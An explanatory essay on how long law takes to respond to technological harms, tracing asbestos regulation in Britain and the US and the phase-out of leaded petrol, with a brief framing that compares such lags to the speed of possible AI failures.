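# How long law takes to answer the harms of new technology, and what that means for AI failures

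## What a regulatory lag is and when its clock starts

A regulatory lag is the time between evidence that a technology does harm and a binding rule that addresses the harm. Many technologies reach the public before anyone has written a rule for them. People use the product for some years, some of them are harmed, somebody notices, and eventually a legislature or government agency restricts it. This took decades for asbestos, leaded petrol and cigarettes. The same sequence has now begun for artificial intelligence (AI), and the older cases can help us judge which AI failures would be over before ordinary law took effect, if that law takes years or decades.

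Measuring the lag between evidence and rule takes some care with dates, because each term can mean several things. Medical researchers have run into the same problem. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers that timed the passage from medical research to patient care. Three separate studies had arrived at the 17-year figure that circulates widely in the field, but their agreement meant very little because they measured different things. One counted from original research to use in practice. Another traced successive generations of papers on the care of newborn babies. The third counted from a drug's discovery to its sale, and its estimates ranged from 10 to 17 years.

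### Five dates

Asbestos is a fire-resistant, fibrous mineral that manufacturers put into insulation, brake linings and building board. Its dust scars the lungs and causes cancer. In *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, Gee and Greenberg trace the British response from a factory inspector's report of 1898 to a ban a century later. The same five kinds of date can describe this case and any other.

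| Date | What it marks | Asbestos in Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First warning | The first documented report, by a competent observer, that the technology harms people | 1898, a factory inspector's report |
| Strong evidence | The first study or inquiry that most independent experts accepted, or later accepted, as showing the harm | 1930, a government survey of 363 workers |
| First binding rule | The first legally enforceable requirement aimed at the harm, however weak | 1931, dust-control regulations |
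| Controlling rule | The rule that removed most of the harmful exposure or practice | 1999, a ban on the last legal type |
| Full effect | The date when the controlling rule applies to everyone it covers | 2005, the end of the last dated exemption |

Britain took 33 years from the first warning to write any rule and 101 years to reach the final ban. Counted from the strong evidence, the first rule took less than two years. The longest count, from the first warning to full effect, is 107 years, and even that understates the delay because *The Asbestos (Prohibitions) (Amendment) Regulations 1999* (1999) left some exemptions with no end date, including one for the brake linings of certain vehicles. All of these figures are correct, so a writer can make officials look prompt or negligent by choosing among them.

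The 1999 ban is a debatable choice for the controlling rule. *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026), an annual publication of Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, reports that widespread industrial use of asbestos had ended around 1980. Choosing the stricter controls of the 1980s instead would give a lag of roughly 90 years. The ban's date is easy to verify, but using it overstates how long heavy exposure went on.

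Historians have argued more about when the clock started. Bartrip (1998) holds in *Too little, too late* that before the late 1920s there were only isolated remarks about asbestos, with no compelling medical evidence and no sustained call for regulation. On this view, critics who start the clock in 1898 rely on hindsight, and the inspectors moved quickly once they faced a real problem. Gee and Greenberg answer, in effect, that officials could have surveyed workers' health from the first warnings with the methods of the day, so the missing evidence was itself part of the delay. I don't expect more archival work to settle this, since the two sides mostly agree on what happened.

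 Counting from the first warning includes the time a society took to investigate, and counting from the strong evidence leaves it out.

A first warning can also be identified only in retrospect, once the hazard has proved real. The European Environment Agency picked 14 hazards about which scientists knew enough by 2001 to judge how well governments had responded, so its sample leaves out warnings that came to nothing. A long lag after a first warning is therefore weak evidence by itself that officials should have acted on the warning at the time.

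The length of a lag also depends on whose law is counted as the response. *Time lags in environmental governance* (Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi, 2025) cites United Nations figures for the time from the first scientific publication to worldwide action, which was 13 years for damage to the ozone layer and 55 to 58 years for mercury, the pesticide DDT and the industrial chemicals known as PCBs. The ozone figure ends with a 1987 treaty, but the United States banned the gases responsible from aerosol cans in 1977, so the lag for that country and that use would be about three years.

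### From a harm to an enforced rule

A harm can pass through seven stages between the first injury and a binding rule: detection, scientific agreement, political attention, a statute, an agency rule, a court challenge and a compliance date.

Detection means that somebody connects the injury with its cause. Coho salmon died in large numbers in city streams of the US Pacific Northwest for several decades before researchers found the cause, a substance that forms when a tyre preservative reacts with ozone and that rain washes off the roads (Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci, 2026, *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*). Scientific agreement comes when most independent experts accept the link. Political attention leads a minister or a legislature to spend time on the problem, and it can come long after scientific agreement. Researchers discovered acid rain in North America in 1963,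 and Congress passed the amendments that dealt with it in 1990. For part of that time the federal government ran a research programme that delayed a solution, according to one account cited by Hocherman and colleagues.

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, such as the US Congress or the British Parliament. It often leaves the technical limits to an agency, a government body with specialist staff. A rule is a binding requirement that the agency writes under the statute. In the United States, an agency may not go beyond the authority its statute gives it (Office of the Federal Register, *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process*, 2013), so if no statute covers a hazard, the agency has to wait for one. Agencies also publish guidance and policy statements, but these impose no new requirements and so do not stop the clock.

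A government can act years sooner when an old statute already gives it the power to regulate. Britain's asbestos regulations of 1931 rested on a 1901 act that let the Home Secretary make rules for dangerous trades, and its 1999 asbestos ban rested on a general workplace-safety act of 1974. Neither had to wait for a new vote on asbestos in Parliament.

US agencies usually make rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency first drafts a proposal. If the draft is "significant" because of its economic effects or the policy issues it raises, the agency must estimate costs and benefits and consider alternatives, and the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the result. Three agencies, among them the Environmental Protection Agency, must also convene a review panel when a draft would have a major impact on small businesses, a step shown in the flow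 chart of the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Basic Guide to Rulemaking and SBs* (2024). The agency then publishes the proposal, with its reasons and legal authority, in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may send comments.

The agency must base its decision on the whole record of comments, data and expert opinion, not on how many comments favor or oppose the proposal. It may drop the proposal, change it or go ahead. If it goes ahead, OIRA reviews a significant rule a second time. The agency then publishes the final rule with its answers to the major criticisms.

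Some of these steps have a usual length. OIRA generally finishes a review within 90 days and can extend it once by 30 days, according to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme. An executive order recommends at least 60 days for comments, and a significant rule normally takes effect no sooner than 60 days after publication. Two 90-day reviews, a 60-day comment period and the 60-day wait after publication add up to 300 days. Any time beyond that goes mostly into gathering data, estimating costs, reading the comments and rewriting, which have no general deadline.

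After a rule is published, the people and companies it affects can sue, and a court can set it aside if the agency exceeded its statutory authority, skipped part of the procedure or acted arbitrarily. The agency may then have to start again with a new proposal. Even if the rule survives, its compliance date may be later than the date it takes effect. Most of the British regulations of 1931 came into force on 1 March 1932, but some sections followed six or twelve months later.

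Governments can skip stages or take them out of order. A US agency that has "good cause", such as an emergency that threatens public health, can issue an interim final rule, which binds people on publication, and consider comments afterwards. Governments can also act before scientists agree. In September 1854 the physician John Snow advised the authorities in London to disable a water pump that he suspected of spreading cholera, and they removed its handle the next day. Most experts still rejected the idea that water carried the disease, and Robert Koch announced the discovery of the bacterium only 30 years later. Snow could find the pattern within days because cholera follows exposure within hours.

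### Latency

Latency is the time between exposure to a hazard and the appearance of the harm. For mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, the Health and Safety Executive says it is typically 30 years or more. Britain recorded 2,146 deaths from the disease in 2024, a quarter of a century after banning asbestos, and most of them resulted from exposure between 1950 and 1980.

Latency can hide most of the harm a product has done. Suppose a product injures the same number of people every year, the injury takes 30 years to appear, and researchers need ten years of cases to prove the cause. By the time they have proof, the product has injured 40 years' worth of people, but only ten years' worth have fallen ill. The other three quarters will still fall ill even if the product is banned that day, because a ban protects only people who have not yet been injured.

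Improving conditions make the risk even harder to prove, a problem that Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". When a factory cuts its dust, nobody can measure the risk at the new level until workers who have known only that level have had 20 to 40 years to fall ill. By then the factory has probably cut its dust again, and its managers can accurately say that the old figures describe conditions that no longer exist. The risk of the present conditions stays unproved for another generation.

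A harm with almost no latency can also be nearly complete before anyone proves its cause, if it spreads fast enough. In the 1990s Asian vultures began dying in huge numbers after feeding on the carcasses of cattle treated with diclofenac, a painkiller that kills these birds within days. Their populations had fallen by more than 95% by early 2002, and Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci note that millions died before researchers identified the cause. India banned veterinary use of the drug in 2006, fairly soon after the link was clear, but by then only a tiny fraction of the birds remained.

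For AI, the regulatory lag should be compared with the failure tempo, which is the time from an AI failure's first clear sign to irreversible harm. A ten-year lag leaves time to prevent much of the damage if the tempo is fifty years, but no time if it is a week.

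## Asbestos, from the warnings of 1898 to the bans

Commercial asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879, and within about twenty years manufacturers had developed more than a hundred products from it. Reports of sick workers started to appear around the same time.

### Thirty years of scattered warnings

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, described asbestos work as one of four dusty trades with a demonstrated danger to health. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged, glass-like particles. Deane explained that the harm was hard to prove because every unhealthy trade keeps some old workers who seem to thrive in it. Only comparative death rates could show the damage, and the inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect them. Few readers would have noticed the warnings. Bartrip points out that asbestos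 took up fewer than six lines of the chief inspector's 536-page report for the following year.

In 1899 Montague Murray, a London hospital doctor, saw a 33-year-old man with diseased lungs who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said that the nine others working in the carding room when he joined had all died at about thirty. Murray described the case in 1906 to a government inquiry into which industrial diseases should qualify for compensation. He added that factories were reportedly now taking considerable trouble over dust, so the disease was less likely to occur. The inquiry left asbestos off its list, and according to Gee and Greenberg nobody checked the man's account of the nine deaths or examined the people who still worked there. A French factory inspector also reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work in 1906, again to little effect.

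The British Factory Department looked again at asbestos, but its survey of 1910–11 found no serious hazard. Experiments on animals in 1912 showed mild scarring of the lungs, and a further inquiry in 1917 found nothing new. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were declining to cover asbestos workers. Insurers could act on suspicion because a mistaken refusal cost them only some premiums, while the Factory Department had to justify any rule to employers who had a legal right to object.

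The evidence improved in the 1920s. Nellie Kershaw, who had worked for Turner Brothers in Rochdale, died in 1924, and a pathologist wrote up her case in the medical literature. Her doctor said he saw 10 to 12 such cases a year. In February 1928, Glasgow's medical officer told the Factory Department about an asbestos worker in hospital with scarred lungs and no sign of tuberculosis, the usual alternative explanation. The department began an inquiry the next month.

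### The survey of 1928–29

Merewether and Price (1930), in *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression*, estimated that about 2,200 people in Britain worked every day with pure or nearly pure asbestos dust. Merewether, a doctor, examined 374 of them. Few workers stayed in the industry for ten years, so he picked those with the longest service. He took each person's work history since leaving school and excluded 11 people whose earlier jobs, such as quarrying or coal mining, might have damaged their lungs. Of the remaining 363, 95 (26.2%) had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that gradually leaves too little healthy tissue for breathing.

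| Years in the industry | Workers examined | With asbestosis | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

Gee and Greenberg give 66% for workers with 20 years' service. That number probably comes from the next table in the 1930 report, where 65.9% is the rate for workers aged 40 to 49.

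The figure of one in four overstates how common the disease was, because long-serving workers were overrepresented in the sample. Merewether corrected for this and estimated rather less than one in eight for these parts of the industry. The sample also left out anyone who had quit because of illness, since all but one of the people he examined were at work that day, and this undercount was harder to correct. The main evidence against the dust was that the disease became more common with years of service, showed no consistent relation to age, and developed sooner in the dustier jobs.

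Merewether was optimistic about prevention. He expected energetic dust control to reduce the disease greatly within about a decade.

### The regulations of 1931

The inspectors moved quickly from the survey to a rule, which they wrote with the manufacturers. They first consulted the chairman of Turner Brothers, then met seven representatives of the firms in July 1930, and left the details to a committee of two inspectors and three industry men. The committee set its "dust datum" at the dust level in one kind of spinning and required precautions only where the air was dustier. Merewether had found that spinners fell ill less often than other workers, but that after about 15 years their rate of illness approached the rate that people in dustier jobs reached after five. On his evidence, workers could still fall ill over a long career even where dust stayed within the datum.

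Bartrip defends the negotiators. He finds no sign that the firms resisted dust control, and he notes that the law allowed only "reasonably practicable" measures. The Trades Union Congress saw the proposals only after the inspectors had settled the main points with the manufacturers, but its medical adviser, a former chief medical inspector, praised the ventilation designs. Everyone involved seems to have believed that better ventilation would solve the problem.

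Inspectors brought only two prosecutions under the regulations between 1931 and 1968. When an MP complained about one Yorkshire asbestos plant in the 1970s, the Parliamentary Ombudsman's report strongly criticised the inspectors for failing to enforce the rules there, which suggests that the low number did not simply mean that firms obeyed. The regulations also covered only parts of manufacturing. They left out people who used the products, such as the insulation workers who fitted asbestos around pipes and boilers, and these workers turned out to face greater risks than those in the factories.

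### Cancer as a second clock

In the 1930s, doctors began to report lung cancer in people with asbestosis. Germany made the combination a compensable disease in 1943, according to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*. In Britain, Turner Brothers ran three investigations and found no evidence of the cancer, though the company doctor admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". In 1953 the firm asked Richard Doll, an independent epidemiologist, to study its workers' deaths.

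Doll followed 113 men whose jobs had probably exposed them to asbestos for two decades or more, and compared their deaths with the rates for all men. He counted 39 deaths, against an expected 15.4, and 11 of them were from lung cancer, against an expected 0.8. Gee and Greenberg put the lung cancer risk at ten times the normal level. The raw numbers give nearly fourteen times, but with only 11 deaths the true figure could be much higher or lower. The company's directors tried to suppress the findings, but Doll published them in 1955. The British government took another 30 years to accept lung cancer from asbestos as an industrial disease, and then only in people who also had asbestosis.

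Smoking made the link between asbestos and lung cancer harder to see in later studies. A 1979 American analysis found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five, smoking alone by ten, and the two together by more than fifty. A doctor who saw a smoker with lung cancer could easily blame the cigarettes alone.

Mesothelioma had no such rival explanation, because it was very rare in people who had not been exposed to asbestos. A doctor named Sleggs noticed unusually many cases in the asbestos-mining country of South Africa's Cape Province. *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand, 1960) described 33 patients, all but one of whom had probably been exposed to blue asbestos. Gee and Greenberg count 47 cases, all but two with known exposure, a count that may include patients found later. Many of the patients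 had never worked in a mine. Wagner and colleagues list housewives, cattle herders and an accountant who had left the district at the age of seven and whose only later contact was auditing a mine's books. Doctors now had to consider that a short or slight exposure could kill someone some 40 years later.

By 1964 the wider medical profession had accepted that asbestos was dangerous. In the United States, Irving Selikoff asked a company for its employees' records. The company refused, so he turned to the trade unions. Of 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis, and their lung cancer rate was seven times normal. In London, Muriel Newhouse reviewed 76 mesothelioma cases in old hospital records. More than half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who had, and a third of the rest had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

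British rules took a long time to catch up. New regulations in 1969 set a limit of 2 million fibres per cubic metre of factory air, without taking cancer into account. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later told a government committee that one worker in ten would get asbestosis at that level. The committee reported in 1979, and one of its main proposals was to ban blue asbestos, which the industry had already withdrawn. Ministers acted on the report only after a 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, who had developed mesothelioma at 47 after working for a few months at the Yorkshire plant. Doll was among those who criticised the film as unscientific and emotional. The government tightened the limits in 1984 and added more controls in 1987 and 1989.

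Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, 44 years after Doll's paper and 35 years after most experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma. The European Union agreed a ban the same year and gave its member states until 2005 to apply it. *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany* attributes the delay largely to the asbestos industry's lobbying. Canada, a major producer, challenged the French and European bans at the World Trade Organization and lost. The organisation ruled that a government may base a health measure on qualified scientific opinion held by only a minority of scientists.

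### The latency lacuna in practice

In 1906 Murray remarked that the factories had cleaned up, the first recorded use of an argument that people in the industry repeated for decades. Nobody could refute it because lung cancer usually appears 20 to 25 years after exposure begins, and most of the 1931 regulations took effect in March 1932. Workers who had known only regulated factories therefore did not start reaching the dangerous years until 1952, and Doll began his study in 1953. He chose men with at least 20 years' service, so practically all of them had started before the rules applied, and a manager could accept every number in his paper and still say that the danger was in the past.

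The firm's side said something close to this at a New York conference in 1964, where Selikoff and Newhouse also presented their results. Based on a study of workers from the regulated part of the Rochdale factory, it suggested that the hazards might be "completely eliminated". The claim had some basis, since the air in the factories had improved. But a lower dose could still be harmful, and because asbestos diseases take years to develop, too few people had breathed the cleaner air for long enough to show whether it was.

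Healthy old workers made the reassurance more convincing. The Turner Brothers doctor visited Canadian mines in 1952 and came back impressed that many men over 70 were still active and vigorous. In the 1980s Gee, then a union safety adviser, met workers who pointed to the retired colleagues at the annual pensioners' party. Both examples left out the workers who had died, a mistake Deane had described in 1898.

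Selikoff partly avoided the problem by studying the most heavily exposed people, insulation workers. They had never had the protection that factory workers had, so nobody could claim that their conditions belonged to the past. Peto later called the earlier concentration on factories a "stupid mistake". Gee and Greenberg propose more generally that where a substance has no known safe level, officials should presume that new conditions are dangerous too. That would have served asbestos workers well, but disproving the presumption would also take 20 to 40 years, so a needless restriction could last that long.

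### The American ban of 1989 and its defeat

In 1918, American doctors published X-ray evidence of lung changes in 15 asbestos workers. A 1938 study by the Public Health Service suggested a limit of 5 million dust particles per cubic foot of air (Lemen and Landrigan, 2017, *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*). Only 12% of the workers studied had more than ten years in the job, and three workers had developed asbestosis at dust levels below the proposed limit. The researchers called the limit tentative. Eight states had nevertheless adopted dust limits by 1942, seven of them at that level, and it remained the recommended limit for some 30 years.

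Congress created a national system of workplace regulation in 1970, and the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its first asbestos limit in May 1971. It lowered the limit in 1972 and again in later decades. Regulators banned asbestos products piecemeal. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped most spraying of asbestos on buildings in 1973, and other agencies and rules ended its use in pipe insulation and wall-patching compounds.

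In 1989 the EPA issued a rule under the Toxic Substances Control Act to ban most remaining asbestos products in stages. Industry sued, and on 18 October 1991 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. At the time, the act required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. The judges did not find asbestos safe, but they held that the EPA had not shown that milder controls would fail and had not properly weighed the costs of the ban or the dangers of the substitutes. The ban survived for a few paper products, flooring felt and any new uses, while brake linings, roofing felt and cement pipe stayed legal.

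In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement. It told the EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and to restrict any chemical that does as far as necessary to remove that risk. In March 2024 the agency used these powers to ban chrysotile, or white asbestos, in brakes, gaskets and the filters that some plants use to make chlorine, with phase-outs that run from months to years. *Asbestos at the Fifth Circuit* (Gelman, 2026) describes chrysotile as the only form of asbestos the country still imports and uses. As an interim protection, chlorine plants have had to meet an exposure limit since 25 November 2024, according to a court filing by the American Chemistry Council (2026), one of the rule's challengers.

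The EPA announced in June 2025 that it would review the ban, but changed its mind three weeks later (Borst 2025, *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*). The lawsuits continued, again in the Fifth Circuit. Industry groups argued that the ban went too far, the United Steelworkers wanted interim protection for more workers, and public health groups and firefighters wanted the ban to cover more fibre types and uses.

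On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed every challenge. In *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Engelhardt (2026) wrote for the three judges that no challenger had shown standing, which requires a concrete injury to the challenger or its members that the rule caused and the court could remedy. The industry associations had addressed standing in about one sentence and had not shown which companies belonged to them. The union had described thousands of exposed workers without naming any. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) explains that the firefighters cited data showing twice the usual rate of mesothelioma in their profession, but the judges considered the future harm to their members too speculative.

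The ban therefore stands, but the court did not decide whether it is lawful. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the same court had vacated the EPA's rule on the solvent methylene chloride two months earlier. Engelhardt mentions a recent decision against "a similar EPA rule" but declines to discuss its implications for other cases. A better-prepared challenger might have won.

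The 2024 rule also leaves large gaps. It does not cover the other fibre types or the asbestos already in buildings, which can still harm the people who repair or demolish them. It gives interim protection to workers who handle asbestos gaskets in titanium dioxide plants, but not to those in most other chemical plants.

### What earlier bans would have saved

Gee and Greenberg report a Dutch estimate of the harm caused by delaying a ban on asbestos. The Netherlands banned it in 1993, and officials expected 52,600 victims and costs of 67 billion guilders between 1969 and 2030. A ban in 1965, soon after experts had accepted the evidence on mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of those people and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. The other 18,600 or so would have fallen ill anyway, presumably because most had already breathed the dust by 1965.

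The study behind the estimate was done for Greenpeace, which campaigned on the issue, so its exact figures deserve some caution. The result also depends on what builders would have used instead. Asbestos prevented fires, and in 1967 the *Lancet* argued that it could save more lives than it endangered. But some American oil refineries were using mineral wool insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, and substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s. An earlier ban would have inconvenienced some trades, but that harm seems very unlikely to have approached the scale of the deaths.

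Gee and Greenberg put the cost for Europe as a whole at €400 billion, multiplying an expected 400,000 cancer deaths by €1 million a life, the value often used in transport studies. This is the cost of the disease, not the amount an earlier ban would have saved. They also argue that strict dust control before 1930, aimed only at asbestosis, would have prevented many of the cancers that nobody yet knew about.

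### The five dates

| Date | Britain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First warning | 1898, Deane's report | 1918, X-ray findings in 15 workers |
| Strong evidence | 1930, Merewether and Price | 1930, the same survey, also published in an American journal |
| First binding rule | 1931, dust control in factories | By 1942, dust limits in eight states; 1971, OSHA's first national limit |
| Controlling rule | 1999, ban on the last legal type | 2024, ban on the remaining uses of chrysotile |
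| Full effect | 2005, except for exemptions with no end date | Not reached by December 2026 |

By these dates, the United States took 106 years to go from first warning to ban, and Britain took 101. The American figure is an even less reliable measure of when heavy use ended, because nearly all of the decline came before the rule that banned the remaining uses. Annual consumption fell from more than 700,000 tons in the 1960s and 1970s to 14,600 tons in 2000, and imports were 343 tons in 2015. Lemen and Landrigan credit workplace limits, partial bans and lawsuits by injured workers for the decline.

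## Leaded petrol, from 1921 to 2021

Doctors knew that lead was a poison long before anyone put it in petrol. Alice Hamilton, the leading American authority on industrial disease, had already documented more than 500 cases of lead poisoning among workers in Illinois. The argument over leaded petrol was therefore, from the beginning, about whether the small amount of lead in car exhaust could harm people in the street.

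### Why firms put lead in petrol

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air before a spark lights it. More compression gives more power, but too much makes some of the mixture explode by itself. This "knock" wastes power and can damage the engine. On 9 December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to a gallon of petrol prevented knock.

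The researchers, including Charles Kettering and Thomas Midgley, knew of other remedies for knock. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) shows that they had studied ethyl alcohol since 1916, and that a blend with 10 to 20% alcohol stopped knock as well as lead did. But treating a gallon with lead cost a penny. Midgley calculated in 1923 that GM could capture 20% of the petrol market and make three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. In 1925 he told chemists that lead was the only material available to prevent knock.

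That was false, though it is less clear whether the alternatives were as cheap. In 1921 Midgley estimated that alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, while in 1925 the Ford Motor Company reported a cost of 10 to 20 cents.

GM put leaded petrol on sale in February 1923. The next year it set up the Ethyl Corporation with Standard Oil of New Jersey, and the partners kept the word "lead" out of the company's name and advertising.

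The first warning came in October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, when William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang near the ground on busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked GM's chairman about this. Midgley replied that GM had considered the question very seriously, although it had no experimental data, and that the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect.

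### Bayway and the conference of 1925

Pure tetraethyl lead is far more dangerous than petrol that contains a little of it. The companies made it in vessels that workers had to open between batches, which exposed them to concentrated vapour. In late October 1924, men at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and became violent. Five died within days, and about 35 others fell seriously ill. Several workers had already died at GM and DuPont plants, but nobody outside the companies had connected the deaths.

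New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. The federal Bureau of Mines then published animal tests that suggested little danger to the public. GM had paid for the tests and controlled the release of the results. Hamilton objected that the researchers had ventilated the cages well and let no lead dust build up, although people were worried about dust in the streets.

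The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Industry speakers blamed the deaths on careless workers and pointed out that nobody had shown any harm to the public. The doctors who opposed them wanted the companies to prove that the product was safe. Hamilton asked how anyone could control conditions across a whole country the way a manager does in a factory. A month earlier, Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed, according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*.

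Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and a paid consultant to Ethyl, replied that 27 months of public use should already have produced some poisonings. This reasoning holds only for a poison that acts quickly and causes obvious illness. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that Hayhurst had privately agreed a week earlier that lead was a hazard, but feared that progress could not continue under restrictions on it. The conference was supposed to last several days and cover the alternatives to lead, but it ended in less than seven hours without discussing them.

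Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of six medical experts investigated. The committee had about seven months and drew its evidence from 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. Some of the workers had damaged red blood cells, but none had obvious lead poisoning. To judge the general public's exposure, the committee relied on a laboratory test by Ethyl, in which about 70% of the lead seemed to stay inside the engine. The engine had run for only 1,000 hours. Kovarik argues that lead builds up in an engine only at first, so the test greatly understated what a car would emit over its life.

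In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the product's distribution and use. It also warned that widespread use or longer exposure might produce harm that its small study had missed, and urged the government to continue the research. Sales resumed. The Public Health Service suggested a maximum amount of lead per gallon and Ethyl agreed to it, but the government neither wrote a regulation nor carried out the research.

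### Robert Kehoe's laboratory

Ethyl, GM and DuPont paid for research on leaded petrol, and from the 1920s to the 1960s nearly all studies of it came from industry-funded researchers. The most influential was Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist at the University of Cincinnati who was also Ethyl's medical director and ran a university laboratory that the three companies had founded.

Kovarik summarises Kehoe's position as four claims: that people absorb lead naturally, that the body can cope with it, that it does no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. The first claim was important because, if people had always carried lead in their bodies, finding it there did not prove that anything was wrong.

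Kehoe first compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with men who did other jobs in the same plant. He found lead in the excreta of both groups and concluded that it was a normal part of the body. His critics had objected in 1925 that everyone in such a plant was exposed. Kehoe eventually accepted this and looked for less exposed subjects in a farming village outside Mexico City. He found lead there too, in the food, the utensils and the villagers, and took this as proof that lead in the body was natural. But he had no way to tell a natural level from contamination that had spread everywhere.

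Kehoe also had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead, some of them for years. From these experiments he set the threshold for symptoms at 80 micrograms per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood for adults and 60 for children. Doctors used these numbers to diagnose lead poisoning for decades. Critics of leaded petrol therefore had to find visibly ill people whose blood lead was below the level at which Kehoe had found symptoms. Subtler damage, such as a small loss of intelligence, did not count, and few people looked for it.

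### Clair Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring the lead in meteorites to calculate the age of the Earth, but lead from the air, the water and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples. He developed much stricter methods to keep it out, which also let him estimate how much lead the environment had contained before people began mining and burning it.

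In 1965 Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had mistaken lead levels typical of the twentieth century for natural ones. The villagers he used for comparison were also contaminated, so comparing others with them could not reveal the full effect of lead. Patterson later confirmed the increase in polar ice and deep-sea sediment, where the upper layers held far more lead than layers from before the industrial revolution.

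The journal had asked Kehoe to review the paper. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publication so that other scientists could demolish the argument. Both men testified to a Senate committee in 1966. Patterson told the senators that nature circulated about 10,000 tonnes of lead a year, while industry and traffic released millions. Because of his position, the Public Health Service did not renew his contract, the American Petroleum Institute stopped funding him, and trustees of his institute wanted him dismissed.

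Patterson proved that modern lead levels were unnatural, but he only inferred that they were harmful. In 1979, Herbert Needleman and colleagues provided better evidence of harm by analysing lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children. Children with more lead had IQs about five points lower on average and did worse at school. Critics with ties to the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating the data, but official inquiries cleared him. Needleman co-wrote the chapter with Gee, so its account of this dispute is not neutral. But a later analysis that pooled seven studies also found that IQ fell by about six points as blood lead rose from below 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre.

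### Catalytic converters and the phase-down of 1973

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburnt fuel by 90%, but set no such target for lead. GM planned to comply by fitting catalytic converters, which break down pollutants in the exhaust on a platinum surface. Lead ruins the platinum, so GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed unleaded petrol for its cars.

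The converter gave the government a reason to act that did not depend on whether lead made anyone ill. It also divided the industries that had defended lead together in 1925. But the reason would no longer hold if somebody invented a converter that tolerated lead, so medical staff at the EPA wanted a separate rule based on health.

The EPA proposed a rule on lead in petrol in February 1972, arguing that the Clean Air Act did not require irrefutable evidence of harm. Few published studies supported the proposal, and the official who wrote it struggled to find scientists willing to defend it in public, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. The agency issued the final rule in December 1973, in the middle of an oil crisis. It estimated that the change would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day, while the industry claimed in a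 newspaper advertisement that it would waste a million.

At the time an average gallon contained 2.2 grams of lead. The rule lowered the limit in steps, from 1.7 grams in 1975 to 0.5 grams in 1979. Each limit applied to the average of all the petrol a refinery made, so the unleaded petrol it sold for new cars helped it comply.

### Ethyl Corp. v. EPA

Ethyl and DuPont sued. They argued that lead in the air had never poisoned anyone and that the effects researchers had seen at low doses were not real harm to health. Late in 1974, a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington found the rule arbitrary. The full court reversed that decision in March 1976, and the Supreme Court left the reversal in place.

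In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, the court held that the Clean Air Act was a precautionary law, under which regulation should come before the harm and ideally prevent it, so the EPA did not have to prove actual injury. The court also allowed the agency to consider petrol together with every other source of lead. This mattered because each source looks minor when a company can insist that it be judged alone.

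The ruling interpreted one statute and did not give agencies a general right to act on suspicion. In 1991, a court overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban, which had been issued under a different act.

### The bans

In 1985, 40% of the petrol sold in the United States was still leaded. The EPA cut the limit on lead from 1.1 to 0.5 grams per gallon that July and to 0.1 grams on 1 January 1986. These limits had nearly eliminated leaded fuel, which was down to 0.6% of sales by 1995, before the ban on selling it for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996.

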